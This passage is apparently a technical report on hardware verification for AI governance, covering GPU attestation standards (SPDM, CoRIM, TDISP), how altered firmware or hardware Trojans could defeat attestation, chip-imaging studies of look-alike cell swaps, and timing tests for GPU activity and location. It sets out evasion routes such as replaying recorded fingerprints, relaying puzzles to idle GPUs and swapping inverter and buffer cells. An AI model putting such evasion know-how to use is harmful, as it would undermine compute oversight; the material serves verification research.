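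SPDM has the most formal status of the specifications in this session. It is maintained by DMTF, an industry body that writes standards for managing computers. DMTF (2026) announced in March 2026 that the international standards organisations ISO and IEC had published SPDM as ISO/IEC 25706:2026. ISO/IEC's *Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection* (2026) covers certificates, firmware measurement and encrypted sessions. ISO and IEC adopted DMTF's text through a procedure for existing industry specifications. Their edition contains SPDM 1.3.1, although DMTF had released version 1.4.0 of its *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2025) in May 2025.

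Products can be further behind. Nvidia (2025) lists SPDM 1.1 in a guide to attestation for its network devices. The supported commands cover certificates, challenges and measurements, but none sets up an encrypted session. Two devices that both support SPDM can therefore offer quite different protection.

The PCI Express base specification, published by the consortium PCI-SIG, now includes two protocols for the same link. Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) encrypts traffic in the link hardware. The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) governs how a confidential virtual machine accepts a device into its protected area. With both in place, a device can exchange data directly with the virtual machine's protected memory, without bounce buffers.

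To start the check, the company's server sends the confidential virtual machine a nonce, a random number that it uses only once. The CPU returns a signed report on the virtual machine (Intel calls this report a quote). Software inside the virtual machine then challenges the GPU with a nonce in the same way. The company therefore learns about the GPU through software covered by the CPU's report, and has to trust both Intel and Nvidia.

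The nonce rules out a recorded reply, but it doesn't show when the chip took its measurements. The IETF notes that a device may have stored the values at boot, long before it signed them. A GPU that has been running for three months could therefore return a new signature over three-month-old hashes. A timestamp on each value would help, but many TEEs have no clock of their own, and the operator controls the clock outside the TEE.

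The GPU's report contains the nonce, the measurements and the versions of the driver and the VBIOS (the firmware that starts the card). The GPU signs the report with its attestation key. The IETF has published a common format for such reports, the Entity Attestation Token (RFC 9711). The format defines how to write a statement about a device, but makers still choose most of the statements. The IETF acknowledges that evidence is often very specific to one device and vendor.

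The verifier follows the certificates from the attestation key through the device key to Nvidia's root key, and uses an online Nvidia service to check whether Nvidia has revoked any of them. If the report's signature is also correct, the verifier reads the driver and VBIOS versions from the report and downloads their reference values from another Nvidia service. The GPU passes only if every measurement matches. The CPU's quote goes through a similar check against Intel's certificates.

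Nvidia publishes these values for its own products. With a common format, one verifier could read the values from every maker. Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues (2026) propose such a format, called CoRIM, in *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest*. They designed it for products with many suppliers, where each company ideally supplies values only for the component it knows best. That suits AI servers, whose CPUs, GPUs and network cards often come from different firms. CoRIM is not yet a standard. The November 2026 draft was in last call, a late round of comments within the IETF group responsible for it.

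Once both reports pass, the company's key server sends the decryption key to the virtual machine, which decrypts the weights and passes them to the GPU over the encrypted link. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) also describes a simpler arrangement, in which only the accelerator can obtain the key. The CPU then does not need a TEE, because it only forwards encrypted data that it cannot read.

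Staff at the data centre may still be able to read the data after a successful attestation check, because attestation protects against a particular person only if the measured software keeps that person out. Schambach and colleagues give the example of Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing programs across many machines. A Kubernetes administrator can open a command line inside a running confidential virtual machine and act as that machine's most privileged user. The CPU's isolation does not prevent this, because the administrator enters through an interface that the virtual machine provides. Their design therefore measures the application separately and releases keys only to the application.

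### When a hash does not match

Suppose the data centre's operator has found a weakness in the GPU's start-up checks, where Ansari expects commercial evaders to concentrate. The operator loads an altered VBIOS that still reports the version number of an approved release. Nvidia's list gives that release a SHA-384 hash (a string of 384 bits) beginning 4f9a, but the altered file's hash begins d217.

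The report contains the right nonce and a correct signature, its certificates lead to Nvidia's root key, and Nvidia has revoked none of them. But the verifier finds d217 where the list has 4f9a and reports a failure. The company's server withholds the decryption key, so the weights stay encrypted on the disk. The operator still has a working GPU and can use it for anything that does not need the company's key.

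The mismatch does not show how serious the change is. Altering a single bit of a file changes about half the bits of its hash, so a harmless correction changes the hash as much as a spying tool would. Nvidia may have released an update and published the wrong values for it. To find out, somebody has to obtain the firmware and examine it.

An operator could also install an old release with a known security hole. Secure boot would accept it because Nvidia signed it, unless the chip also blocks old versions. The verifier might accept it too, because it looks up reference values by the version in the report, and the old release would match the values for its version. To prevent this, Nvidia could withdraw the old values, or the company could set a minimum version. Birkholz and colleagues allow for such a minimum in CoRIM, where a reference value can be either an exact hash or a minimum security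 version number. Someone still has to set the minimum and raise it when researchers find a new flaw.

### What a valid signature proves

A verifier can detect the altered VBIOS only if the chip reports its hash truthfully. The mathematics of signatures does not test this. Let m be the report, sk the chip's private key and pk the matching public key. The chip computes a signature

σ = Sign(sk, m),

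and the verifier accepts if

Verify(pk, m, σ) = 1.

The verifier's calculation uses only the public key, the report and the signature, so it cannot show how the circuit produced m. On a correctly built chip, m contains the hash of the loaded firmware. A compromised chip could insert the approved hash, which anyone can look up, whatever firmware was loaded. Both chips would send the same report, and the verifier would accept both. In the example, the operator would have received the key if the chip had signed 4f9a instead of d217.

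A copied key would have the same effect. A hardware Trojan elsewhere on the chip would not have to alter the report, because the hashes cover firmware and settings, not transistors. A valid signature therefore proves only that the signer has the key, and anyone checking it relies on the maker's word that the signer is an unmodified chip.

This makes the maker's root key very powerful. According to the IETF, a verifier trusts a manufacturer by storing the manufacturer's public key in a list of trust anchors. It then accepts the devices that key endorses. Whoever controlled Nvidia's root key could certify an ordinary computer as an H100, and that computer could send a perfect report to any verifier that relies on Nvidia's endorsement alone. A thief might do this, and so might a government that can give the company secret orders.

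How much this matters depends on whom the customer distrusts. A hospital that worries about its cloud provider's staff gains a good deal, because it can rely on two chipmakers whose products it was already using instead of trusting everyone with access to the servers. A state that suspects American chipmakers gains much less, because Nvidia and Intel issue the certificates that the check depends on.

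Owners can reduce this dependence for their own machines. The IETF describes owners who run their own endorser or put the keys of individual devices directly into the verifier's list. The verifier would then not automatically accept a new key from the maker. This prevents someone from passing off a nonexistent H100 as real, but it doesn't protect against an altered circuit in a real one. A regulator checking other people's chips would also need a reliable list of the chips' keys, such as the registry that Ansari describes.

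Intel offers something similar for its older SGX technology. Ruiloba Portilla notes that organisations can run their own attestation service for it instead of using Intel's. However, the keys inside the processors are still the ones that Intel certified.

With an open design such as Caliptra, outsiders can read the logic that measures and signs. To confirm that a finished chip contains this logic unchanged, they still need the destructive imaging that an auditor would use. Checking this block is a smaller task than checking a whole GPU, because the block has far fewer transistors and its design is public. Imaging doesn't show how the factory handles keys, so an auditor would have to inspect that separately.

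### Hopper, Blackwell and the other accelerators

In *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, written around the start of 2026, the blogger elsiejang1 found that only Nvidia's GPUs appeared to offer confidential computing on the accelerator itself, at least among the chips that American frontier companies use. Nvidia shipped the feature in July 2023 on the H100, the first GPU to have it. The protection has changed since then, so a certificate that confirms only "confidential computing" on an Nvidia chip leaves out important differences.

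Hopper chips block requests to GPU memory from outside the protected session, but they do not encrypt the data stored there. To read the data, an attacker would have to tap connections inside the chip package. That is much harder than tapping a memory module on a circuit board, but a state might manage it. elsiejang1 adds that some information about commands and synchronisation crosses the link to the CPU unencrypted, and that the timing of memory transfers could leak information. Hopper also does not support confidential computing for large-scale training.

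Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, adds encryption of the traffic between GPUs. This matters because large models are spread over several GPUs that constantly exchange intermediate results. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) studies a server with eight B200 GPUs from this generation and lists three encrypted channels: bulk copies between CPU and GPU, commands sent to the GPU, and traffic over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs. The bulk copies still go through bounce buffers. One NVLink function, which sends the same data to several GPUs at once, does not work in confidential mode.

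The evidence on Blackwell's memory is weaker. Asad and Grunseid write that data remain encrypted in GPU memory, but their own list of encrypted channels omits memory. They measured only speed and assumed the security guarantees hold, so their paper does not show whether Blackwell encrypts its memory or, like Hopper, only restricts access to it.

| Feature | Hopper (H100, H200) | Blackwell (B200) |
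|---|---|---|
| GPU memory | Restricted access, no encryption | Asad and Grunseid describe it as encrypted but did not test this |
| Data between CPU and GPU | Encrypted, through bounce buffers | Encrypted, through bounce buffers |
| Commands to the GPU | Some information unencrypted | Encrypted command channel |
| Traffic between GPUs in one server | No link encryption | Encrypted NVLink |
| Training | No support for large-scale confidential training | Tested on eight GPUs in one server |

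AMD's Instinct GPUs can instead work with SEV-TIO, which uses PCI-SIG's TDISP to bring a device inside the protection of a confidential virtual machine. elsiejang1 considers this weaker than Nvidia's approach, because the GPU has no TEE of its own and its safety depends on the CPU and the link, and researchers have already attacked the CPU side. But TDISP is a published protocol that any maker can implement, so AMD's approach may be easier to standardise. A regulator might have to choose between a common method with weaker isolation and a stronger one owned by one company.

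Google's seventh-generation TPU has a root of trust and secure boot, but a Google representative told a workshop in October 2025 that TPUs did not yet support confidential computing on the accelerator. She said Google might plan to add it if demand grew. According to elsiejang1, Nvidia began working on the feature because one customer asked for it. Amazon uses its Nitro system to isolate customers from one another, and can attest the software on a server before anyone decrypts a model there. But its Trainium and Inferentia chips appeared to have no on-chip memory encryption comparable to Nvidia's protection.

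These gaps matter because AI companies use several kinds of chips. Anthropic, for example, uses Nvidia GPUs, Google TPUs and Amazon's chips, so its weights are only as safe as the least protected of these makes them. A rule that only Nvidia's GPUs could satisfy would either exclude all other accelerators or force their makers to redesign them.

Chinese companies take part in the standards work. Birkholz and colleagues include a Huawei employee as well as employees of Nvidia and Arm. The ISO/IEC text of SPDM also allows signatures with SM2, a Chinese national algorithm, so a Chinese accelerator could use the common protocol with Chinese cryptography, provided the verifier also supports it. This suggests that a shared reporting format is politically possible even between countries that would never accept each other's root keys, though it does not establish that Huawei's Ascend accelerators,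 or any other Chinese accelerators, have a TEE.

### What exists and what a full standard would add

The existing specifications fit together reasonably well. They mostly govern how devices and verifiers communicate, and leave the maker to decide how strong the protection is.

| Part of the session | Specification | Status | What it leaves to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roles and messages | RFC 9334 | Published in January 2023, informational | The protocol |
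| Signed report | Entity Attestation Token, RFC 9711 | Published | Which statements a chip must make |
| Identity, measurements and session key | SPDM | Version 1.4.0; ISO/IEC 25706:2026 contains 1.3.1 | Which features a device must have |
| Link between CPU and accelerator | PCI-SIG's IDE and TDISP | In the PCI Express base specification | Whether a maker adopts them |
| Reference values | CoRIM | Draft in last call, November 2026 | Who checks the values |
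| Root of trust | Caliptra | Open design, voluntary | The rest of the chip and the factory |

Ruiloba Portilla surveyed 84 standards from 19 organisations and found that 14% applied to GPUs, 23% focused on CPUs and 56% did not depend on the type of processor. He also found no universal attestation protocol. The survey was a student project that used AI tools to find and classify the standards, so the percentages are rough. They may also exaggerate the shortage of standards for GPUs, since Nvidia's GPUs use SPDM, which is not specific to GPUs. His claim that no standard specifically governs the secure channel between a CPU's TEE and GPU memory is hard to reconcile with TDISP, at least for the link itself. His finding about attestation is better supported, since Intel, AMD and Nvidia each have their own certificates and checking procedures.

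National standards have similar gaps. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published guidance on hardware security in its IR 8320 series since 2021. According to elsiejang1, none of these documents covers confidential computing on accelerators, and NIST last updated its guidance on the subject in February 2023, five months before the first confidential GPUs shipped. China's GB/T 41388-2022 sets basic security requirements for TEEs, but the "T" marks it as a recommended standard, which companies do not have to follow unless another rule requires it.

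A full standard would need to define a minimum set of hardware features. It could draw on *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the research organisation RAND, which set conditions for protecting models against highly capable attackers. As elsiejang1 summarises them, the TEE must resist physical attacks, the key that encrypts the weights must never leave the TEE, and the TEE must run only audited, signed code that cannot output the weights. RAND noted that GPU implementations at the time did not meet the first condition. A standard for regulators would probably also have to require encryption between chips and a defence against old firmware. Requiring only what every maker already offers would guarantee little, but no accelerator available in 2024 would have met a standard set at RAND's level.

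Makers would also have to agree on what a report contains. A useful minimum would be the chip's model and identity, the version and hash of each piece of firmware, whether confidential mode is on and whether debugging is off. Identity is the difficult item. The IETF mentions Direct Anonymous Attestation, which lets a device prove that it belongs to a large group without revealing which member it is. That would satisfy a customer who only wants to know that a chip is a genuine H100, but it would not help an authority that wants to match each chip to a registry.

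The IETF describes two routes that a chip's report can take. In the background-check model, the chip's evidence goes to the relying party, which forwards it to a verifier. In the passport model, the chip's owner gets a signed result from the verifier and presents it to whoever needs it. The passport model suits regulators better. The verifier can translate each maker's evidence into a common result, so the regulator can deal with many types of chip without understanding all of them. The regulator also sees less of the owner's configuration, but has to trust the verifier. If every maker verified its own chips, a common format would make the results easier to read but not more reliable.

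Reports about past work would also need to be standardised. Ruiloba Portilla found no standard for tamper-evident activity logs inside a TEE, or for publishing a short hash that commits an operator to a long log without revealing it. Confidentiality also conflicts with inspection. Asad and Grunseid found that Nvidia's software disables detailed profiling in confidential mode so that the readings cannot leak protected data, but an inspector might need similar readings to estimate how much computation a chip has done. The standard would have to specify a coarse total that the chip could still report safely, such as the number of operations per day.

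None of this would show that a product resists attack. A laboratory can confirm that a chip sends well-formed SPDM messages without trying to extract its key. The IETF has a rough scale for how well keys are protected, from isolation by an ordinary operating system to special hardware that resists attackers who open the chip, disturb its power supply or clock, or read secrets from its power consumption. A standard could turn this scale into grades and require an independent laboratory to test products against them. The laboratory could possibly use the Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408), an international scheme for evaluating security products. Only five of the 84 standards in Ruiloba Portilla's survey concerned certification, and he rated just one of them highly relevant to checking AI hardware.

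Such a laboratory could also take over part of the maker's role. CoRIM allows several parties to sign the same set of reference values, so Nvidia could sign the values for a firmware release and a laboratory that had reviewed the source code could add its own signature. Verifiers could then choose to accept only releases with both signatures. Two rival states could each appoint a laboratory. Requiring a laboratory's signature would make it much harder for the maker to slip a malicious update past its customers, although a chip designed to misreport its firmware could still report an approved hash. Device certificates would be harder to co-sign, because a second signatory would have to watch the factory install a key to know that it belongs to a real chip.

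Whoever controls the root keys can also revoke a chip's certificate. If someone extracts the key of one GPU, Nvidia can revoke that GPU's certificate and the others keep working. A flaw in the circuitry of a whole generation is much worse because nobody can patch it. The maker would have to revoke every chip in that generation, including those of honest owners, or let verifiers keep accepting reports that an attacker could forge. The maker has a commercial reason to delay revocation. Foreign buyers may instead worry that a government could order the maker to revoke their chips during a dispute. The chips would still run, but any customer or key server that required attestation would reject them.

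A standard would therefore have to set out who can order a revocation, on what evidence, and how quickly verifiers must apply it. A verifier that queries the maker's server before every session detects a revocation at once, but cannot approve anything when the server is down. If it stores each answer for a day, it can keep working through short outages, but a stolen key may stay usable for up to a day after the maker revokes it.

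Covering whole clusters may be the hardest part. Pattern Labs and Anthropic excluded connections between accelerators from their study, and Asad and Grunseid did not measure transfers between servers. A complete check of a cluster of 10,000 GPUs, with eight to a server, would produce 10,000 GPU reports and at least 1,250 CPU reports, not counting network equipment. If each GPU independently had a 0.1% chance of an innocent mismatch on a given day, such as a missed update, the chance that all 10,000 matched would be 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. A rule that withheld the key unless every chip passed would almost never let the cluster start. The standard would have to let the system exclude failing chips, continue without them, and record which chips took part.

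Ten thousand valid reports would also not show that these chips were the only ones used for the job. Each chip would have to report which other chips it had encrypted connections to, so that a verifier could reconstruct the cluster and notice any unknown members. CoRIM partly helps because it can describe a device made of several parts, but a cluster's membership changes from one job to the next.

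Operators can also leave confidential mode off. On the B200 server, they choose this setting before starting a virtual machine, and the GPU computes just as well with the mode off. A missing attestation report is therefore not a sign of wrongdoing unless a rule requires confidential mode for that work. A regulator who wanted to rely on attestation would have to impose such a rule, and would need another way to find chips that never send a report.

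## Laboratory tests of chip inspection and confidential computing

Attestation will not expose a chip with altered circuits, because the chip can still send perfect reports. Finding the alterations requires inspecting the circuits. Researchers have tried this on real chips and measured what they missed, but those chips were much simpler than AI accelerators.

### Opening a chip and comparing it with its layout

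The laboratory first removes the package, with acid if it is plastic or by milling if several dies sit under one metal lid. It often destroys one sample at the start by cutting through it to see what the layers are made of and how thick they are. Technicians then strip another sample layer by layer with chemicals, abrasives or ion beams, and photograph each layer under a scanning electron microscope. Each picture covers only a small patch, so software stitches overlapping pictures into a map of each layer. It then stacks the maps, identifies the transistors and wires, and reconstructs the circuit. Errors at one step degrade the results of the next. Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 187 papers on this kind of reverse engineering and noted that perfect results require several samples of the same chip.

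An inspector who has the maker's layout file can skip most of this. Designers assemble logic from a library of standard cells, small ready-made blocks that each do one simple operation. The cells' transistors lie in the lowest layer, so the inspector can remove the silicon underneath, take pictures of that layer from the back, and see which cell is in each position. The inspector then only has to compare the pictures with the layout file, which lists the cell that should be in each position.

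*Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), by Puschner, Moos and colleagues, reported a blind test of this comparison. It used four chips that Moos had designed during his doctorate. They were made with 90, 65, 40 and 28 nm processes (a smaller number means a newer and denser generation). A red team planted ten changes per chip, or 40 among 3.4 million cells. A blue team then searched for them without knowing where they were or what they looked like. Nobody could rebuild the finished chips, so the red team altered the layout files, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*. The algorithm looks for mismatches between a chip and its layout file, so it works the same way whichever of the two was changed.

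The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes. It found all 16 cells that the red team had added in places where the other map had only filler, and 21 of the 24 cells that the red team had swapped for a different type. The three misses were all on the 28 nm chip, where the team caught three of six swaps. With so few swaps, that result is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere between about 12% and 88%.

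The team also raised 517 false alarms, 360 of them on the 28 nm chip. Dust and debris caused 161 of the total. Photographing each chip took 23 to 53 hours, and the detection software ran for another two to five. Puschner called the results a reason for cautious optimism. His colleague Steffen Becker expected that a clean room and a microscope made for chip imaging would help, and that machine learning could probably catch the three misses.

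### Cells that look alike

Becker's expectation holds only if the problem was caused by poor image quality, because a cleaner image will not help if two kinds of cell really look the same from the back. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 2023 images to find out which was the case. They overlaid 50 examples of each cell type to cancel out random noise, then compared the positions of the vias, vertical metal contacts that show up as bright dots. Two cells whose dots all coincide get a similarity score of 1.

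Pairs of cells with different functions had an average score of 0.35 to 0.37 on the three older chips and 0.5 on the 28 nm chip, where five pairs scored the maximum of 1. The 90 nm and 40 nm libraries each had one pair that scored 1. The 65 nm library had none, though its closest pair reached 0.97.

Many of the closest pairs are logical opposites. An inverter turns a 1 into a 0, while a buffer passes the signal on unchanged, and at 28 nm some inverters and buffers have identical dots. Swapping one for the other reverses a signal without changing the wiring. Dorschel and colleagues showed in a design file that two such swaps were enough to make a small open-source processor treat every program as fully privileged. They did not manufacture the altered processor, and they concede that such a crude backdoor would be discovered as soon as an ordinary program tried something forbidden and succeeded.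 A backdoor activated by a secret trigger would need many more swaps.

Their method also did better than the original one at finding the planted swaps.

| Process | Cells on the chip | Swaps found in 2023 | False alarms about swaps in 2023 | Swaps found by Dorschel and colleagues | Their false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 | more than 5,000 |
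| 40 nm | 917,819 | 6 of 6 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 3 of 6 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 |

The perfect record calls for some caution because the 2023 team searched blind, whereas the later team worked on a published dataset and included Moos, who had planted the changes. The paper also claims fewer false alarms on three of the four chips, but its figures show an improvement on only two. At 65 nm, bright specks in the images looked like vias, and the method raised far too many false alarms. The older method, which compares whole images of cells, did much better there, and Dorschel and colleagues suggest using both.

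The 2023 red team chose its swaps at random. A real attacker would choose look-alike cells, and both methods fail against those, so s in the sampling formula would be close to zero. The software could flag every cell that might be a look-alike, but for one pair at 28 nm this would mean 5,727 flagged cells on a single chip, and Dorschel and colleagues doubt that a skilled human would tell them apart any better. Images that show how the silicon was doped (treated with impurities to make it conduct) could separate some of the pairs, but imaging a whole die this way would be expensive and difficult.

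Prevention looks much easier. When Dorschel and colleagues set their design software to avoid the nine cell types in the five identical pairs, the 28 nm processor grew by 0.013%, its timing worsened by 0.047% and it used 0.022% more power. An attacker could still insert one of the banned cells, but nothing in the legitimate design would resemble it. An audit mandate could therefore require makers to leave such cells out, which would improve detection more than a better microscope would. However, this would help only with chips not yet designed. The test processor also ran at 50 MHz, and a GPU that runs more than twenty times as fast may have less timing slack for substitutions.

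All these results assume that the designer is honest and that the attacker only adds or swaps cells, either at the factory or while the design is on its way there. Tampering with the doping at the factory would not change the layout.

### How far this reaches towards AI chips

TSMC makes Nvidia's H100 on a process it markets as 4 nm. The H100's transistors are FinFETs, which stand up from the silicon like fins, whereas those on the 28 nm test chip lie flat. Karadağ and colleagues found only four papers that dealt with FinFET chips and none on gate-all-around transistors, which manufacturers introduced around 2022. Most published work concerns processes dating from 1999 to 2010.

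This may understate what is possible. Another 39 papers did not disclose the process they examined, and the review left out work devoted mainly to Trojans. Because the equipment costs millions of dollars, most of the practical expertise belongs to government agencies, defence contractors and specialised companies, which have little reason to publish. But an international inspectorate would have to convince states that lack access to this unpublished knowledge, and it would have little public evidence to show them. Karadağ and colleagues tried to reproduce the main results behind the 30 sets of data and software that researchers had released, and succeeded with seven.

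Dorschel and colleagues predict that look-alike cells will become more common as processes shrink, because denser layouts are more regular, but this is a guess based on a single 28 nm library. Someone with access to a newer library could check it without opening a chip, since the comparison works equally well on via positions taken from the manufacturer's files.

Chip size is a more certain obstacle. The 2023 team spent about 36 hours photographing 0.96 mm² of the 28 nm chip. The H100's main die measures 814 mm². At the same speed, one microscope would need about 30,000 hours, or three and a half years, to photograph one layer of one chip. Smaller features also need finer pictures. Halving the pixel width would quadruple the number of pixels and raise the total to about 14 years. Several microscopes could share the work, and purpose-built ones may be much faster, but they would have to be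 hundreds of times faster before an inspectorate could do full scans routinely.

The number of false alarms also grows with the size of the chip. Even at the excellent rate of 91 per 1.47 million cells, a chip with a billion cells would have about 62,000 places for a person to examine. A GPU contains more than a hundred copies of the same processing block, which might help because an alteration in one copy should stand out against the others. But an attacker would presumably avoid those blocks or alter all of them.

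X-rays can image a chip in three dimensions without stripping its layers, so in principle an inspector could return the chip afterwards. But getting the sharpest images still damages it. The Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record* announced a resolution of 4 nm on a microchip in 2024, compared with 15 nm in 2017, using a Swiss synchrotron (a particle accelerator that produces intense X-rays). According to a caption, the sample was a piece less than 5 micrometres across that the researchers had cut from the chip with an ion beam. Covering an H100 would take more than 40 million such pieces.

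More recently, *BeST* (2026) reconstructed a selected region of a commercial 40 nm microcontroller in voxels 8.8 nm wide. The researchers did not have to cut the chip into tiny pieces, but they still had to expose the die and thin it from the back. Images made without a particle accelerator are far coarser. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026) concludes that the semiconductor industry has no great option for quick, non-destructive imaging at resolutions below 500 nm in its own laboratories. A standard cell at 28 nm is only a few times wider than 500 nm, so an image at that resolution could not show its vias.

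### Measuring a GPU's activity without trusting it

Timing tests aim to determine from outside how busy a GPU is, or which GPU it is, without relying on the maker's keys or counters. They do not use a microscope or look for Trojans.

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) reports four such tests, run in February 2026 on an H100 and the much older and smaller T4. The verifier sends the GPU a puzzle and times the answer. A GPU that is secretly doing other work has less capacity left for the puzzle, so it should answer late. Three of the puzzles load different parts of the chip: one requires a search through many possible inputs, one a long chain of calculations that cannot run in parallel, and one the large matrix multiplications that dominate AI work.

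In the fourth, the verifier fills 60 GB of the GPU's own memory with random data and, at unpredictable moments, requests a calculation that uses it. If the operator has moved the data to the server's ordinary memory to make room for a model, the GPU must fetch it over a slower connection. On the H100, this delayed the answer by more than 350 milliseconds, long enough to detect over a network. When the researchers loaded Qwen2.5-72B, a language model too large to fit in the GPU's memory alongside the test data, some of that data spilled out and the answers slowed noticeably.

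Smaller models also affected the puzzles. On the T4, the search puzzle took longer to answer while a 7-billion-parameter model occupied about 9 GB of memory than while a 1.1-billion-parameter model occupied about 2 GB, and it was fastest when no model was running. But these three puzzles work by keeping the GPU busy, so honest users lose speed and use more power for as long as the monitoring continues. The memory test uses very little power, because the verifier sends queries only at random intervals of up to two minutes, but it ties up memory. A user who must reserve 60 GB of a standard H100's 80 GB for random data has a quarter of the memory left.

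For that reason the memory test seems better suited to chips that are supposed to be idle. If a treaty required a state to switch off part of a cluster, inspectors could fill the memory of those GPUs and check that it stayed full. The owner could still run small models in the remaining space, but inspectors would detect a model that needed the whole memory.

Monfared and colleagues allow for the strongest adversary, a dishonest server and a dishonest GPU at once, but their experiments did not have anyone try to cheat. The researchers themselves placed the data in fast or slow memory and ran ordinary language models alongside the puzzles. The timing gap persisted over remote connections and when the GPU had accessed the data shortly before the question. They give no rates for false alarms or missed violations because they have not yet fixed a threshold between a normal answer and a late one.

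They also accept that an operator may pass a puzzle to another GPU of the same model. This is harmless for a customer renting one card. But an owner with 10,000 identical GPUs could keep a few hundred idle and use them to solve puzzles meant for the rest. To prevent this, the verifier would have to send puzzles to all 10,000 at once, and even then the owner could use undeclared GPUs to solve some of them.

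### Telling GPUs apart by their timing

Fingerprints like those Tee and Happel propose would make questions about substitutes easier to settle. In June 2026 Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, measured such fingerprints on five rented Nvidia GPUs: a V100, an H200, a B200 and two cards from the Blackwell generation, the RTX 5090 and the RTX PRO 6000. A GPU contains many small processors, and some are further than others from a given part of the memory. The test measures how long each processor takes to reach various memory locations, which yields a map of delays. Any customer can run it without special permissions.

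The map barely changed during six hours at full load on the RTX 5090. A typical processor's delay varied by 0.09 clock cycles, against an average of about 350, and every later map correlated with the first at more than 0.9997. Heat and heavy use would therefore not make a genuine GPU look like a different one.

The evidence that maps differ between GPUs is limited. A classifier assigned processors to the correct card with 100% accuracy, but the test included only two cards, and they were different products. The RTX 5090 has 170 active processors and the RTX PRO 6000 has 188. Alpay and Alpay acknowledge that this does not show whether two cards of the same model can be told apart, and they cite earlier fingerprinting studies for the claim that they can. Nearly everything a regulator wants to know concerns cards of the same model, and a fleet of 10,000 H100s contains about 50 million pairs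 that might be confused.

The evidence was more convincing for checking a chip's model. Alpay and Alpay found no division in the V100's memory. The H200's 132 processors fell into two groups of 66, and crossing between them added 31 cycles. The B200's 148 fell into two groups of 74, and crossing added 30 cycles. The B200 consists of two dies joined in one package, so the split makes physical sense. The added delay is also more than 300 times the normal variation, which makes it very unlikely to be noise. A cloud provider that charged for a B200 and supplied a V100 would have trouble imitating this pattern. However, Alpay and Alpay tested only one card of each type, so nobody knows how much the pattern varies within a model.

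Alpay and Alpay also tested location from signal delay. Their first attempt, using 30 public landmarks, located a machine in Sofia only to within a continent. Of eleven candidate locations, including the true one, it ruled out nine and wrongly allowed Reykjavik. For the B200 they switched to RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of volunteer measuring devices. Of the 169 devices that responded, they discarded one that reported an impossibly short delay, evidently because its registered position was wrong. The other 168 placed the machine within 44 km of its claimed data centre. For the V100, which had fewer landmarks nearby, the figure was 270 km.

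Those distances are too optimistic against a determined cheat, because Alpay and Alpay assumed that signals travel at the speed of light in glass fibre. The nearest device measured 0.79 ms, which gives a radius of 79 km on that assumption but about 119 km at the speed of light in vacuum. The false locations in the published list were cities such as Sydney, Tokyo and New York, so the test is weak evidence that the method can tell apart two sites on either side of a border.

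Alpay and Alpay expect the opponent to be a cloud provider or reseller who swaps the GPU, moves the job, lies about the site or replays old evidence. They argue that the map of delays also defeats a relay, in which a machine in a permitted country answers for a GPU elsewhere, because the relay's GPU would have a different map. This is doubtful if the owner is hostile. In the B200 test, the location signals went to a network port on the server, while the map came from a separate program on the GPU. A hash binds the two results, but it does not prove that both came from the same building. The map is also just a list of numbers, so an owner who had recorded it once could send it again from anywhere, unless the verifier tied each measurement to a nonce and timed the reply. Alpay and Alpay do not claim that their method is tamper-proof, and they recommend attestation wherever the hardware supports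 it.

### Attacks on confidential computing

Monfared and colleagues turned to timing partly because they distrust TEEs, which researchers have repeatedly broken in ordinary processors. The Foreshadow and CacheOut attacks exploited side effects of how processors work internally, while Plundervolt and a voltage attack on AMD's SEV induced faults.

The most relevant recent case is TEE.fail, an attack that Chuang and colleagues published in 2025. It broke the isolation that TEEs are meant to provide, using inexpensive equipment and physical access to the connection between a server's processor and its DDR5 memory. Monfared and colleagues report that Nvidia has responded to this type of attack by saying that advanced physical and side-channel attacks are outside the scope of its confidential computing. Also in 2025, Gu and colleagues reverse-engineered the internal workings of Nvidia's confidential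 mode, which gives later researchers a starting point but is not itself a breach.

DDR5 is the CPU's memory, and an H100 keeps its data in separate memory inside its own package. But the GPU's report usually reaches the customer through the CPU's TEE. If the CPU's protection fails, the customer can no longer rely on the report, even when the GPU is intact and the report is accurate.

Nvidia's position is defensible for customers of a large cloud company, whose guards and cameras make it hard for anyone to attach equipment to a server unnoticed. A regulator who suspects the server's owner can't rely on this security, because the guards work for the owner.

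### From a few test chips to a hostile data centre

A successful attack generalises more easily than a successful inspection. Once researchers have broken one server of a given design, every server of that design is suspect until its maker shows otherwise. Recognising two GPUs or finding six swaps is evidence that an inspection method can work, but not that it works in general.

Extracting one machine's signing key in a physical attack would not let an owner falsify reports across a large cluster if the verifier kept a register of keys, because the verifier would notice thousands of chips using the same key. The owner would have to open thousands of servers, which is much more work than a laboratory demonstration, and staff might talk about it. The register would not help if the owner needed false reports from only a handful of machines, or if the verifier accepted anonymous proofs.

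Inspection is also hard to scale. At the speed of the 2023 study, one microscope would need about a thousand years to photograph a single layer of 299 H100s, the sample needed when 1% of chips are altered. Inspecting only the root of trust, assuming it occupies one square millimetre, would take about 15 months for the same sample at 28 nm resolution and perhaps five years at twice that resolution. A few microscopes would be enough for that, but the rest of each chip would go unchecked.

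Remote tests can reach every chip, but at that scale even a small error rate produces many wrong results. Monfared and colleagues plotted 550 memory measurements on the H100. Even if none had fallen on the wrong side of a threshold, the true error rate could still be about 0.5%. A verifier who tested 10,000 GPUs once a minute on average would run 14.4 million tests a day and, at that error rate, get almost 80,000 wrong results. Repeating failed tests would remove most of these errors if they were independent, but network congestion delays many responses at once, and an owner with something to hide could cause it deliberately.

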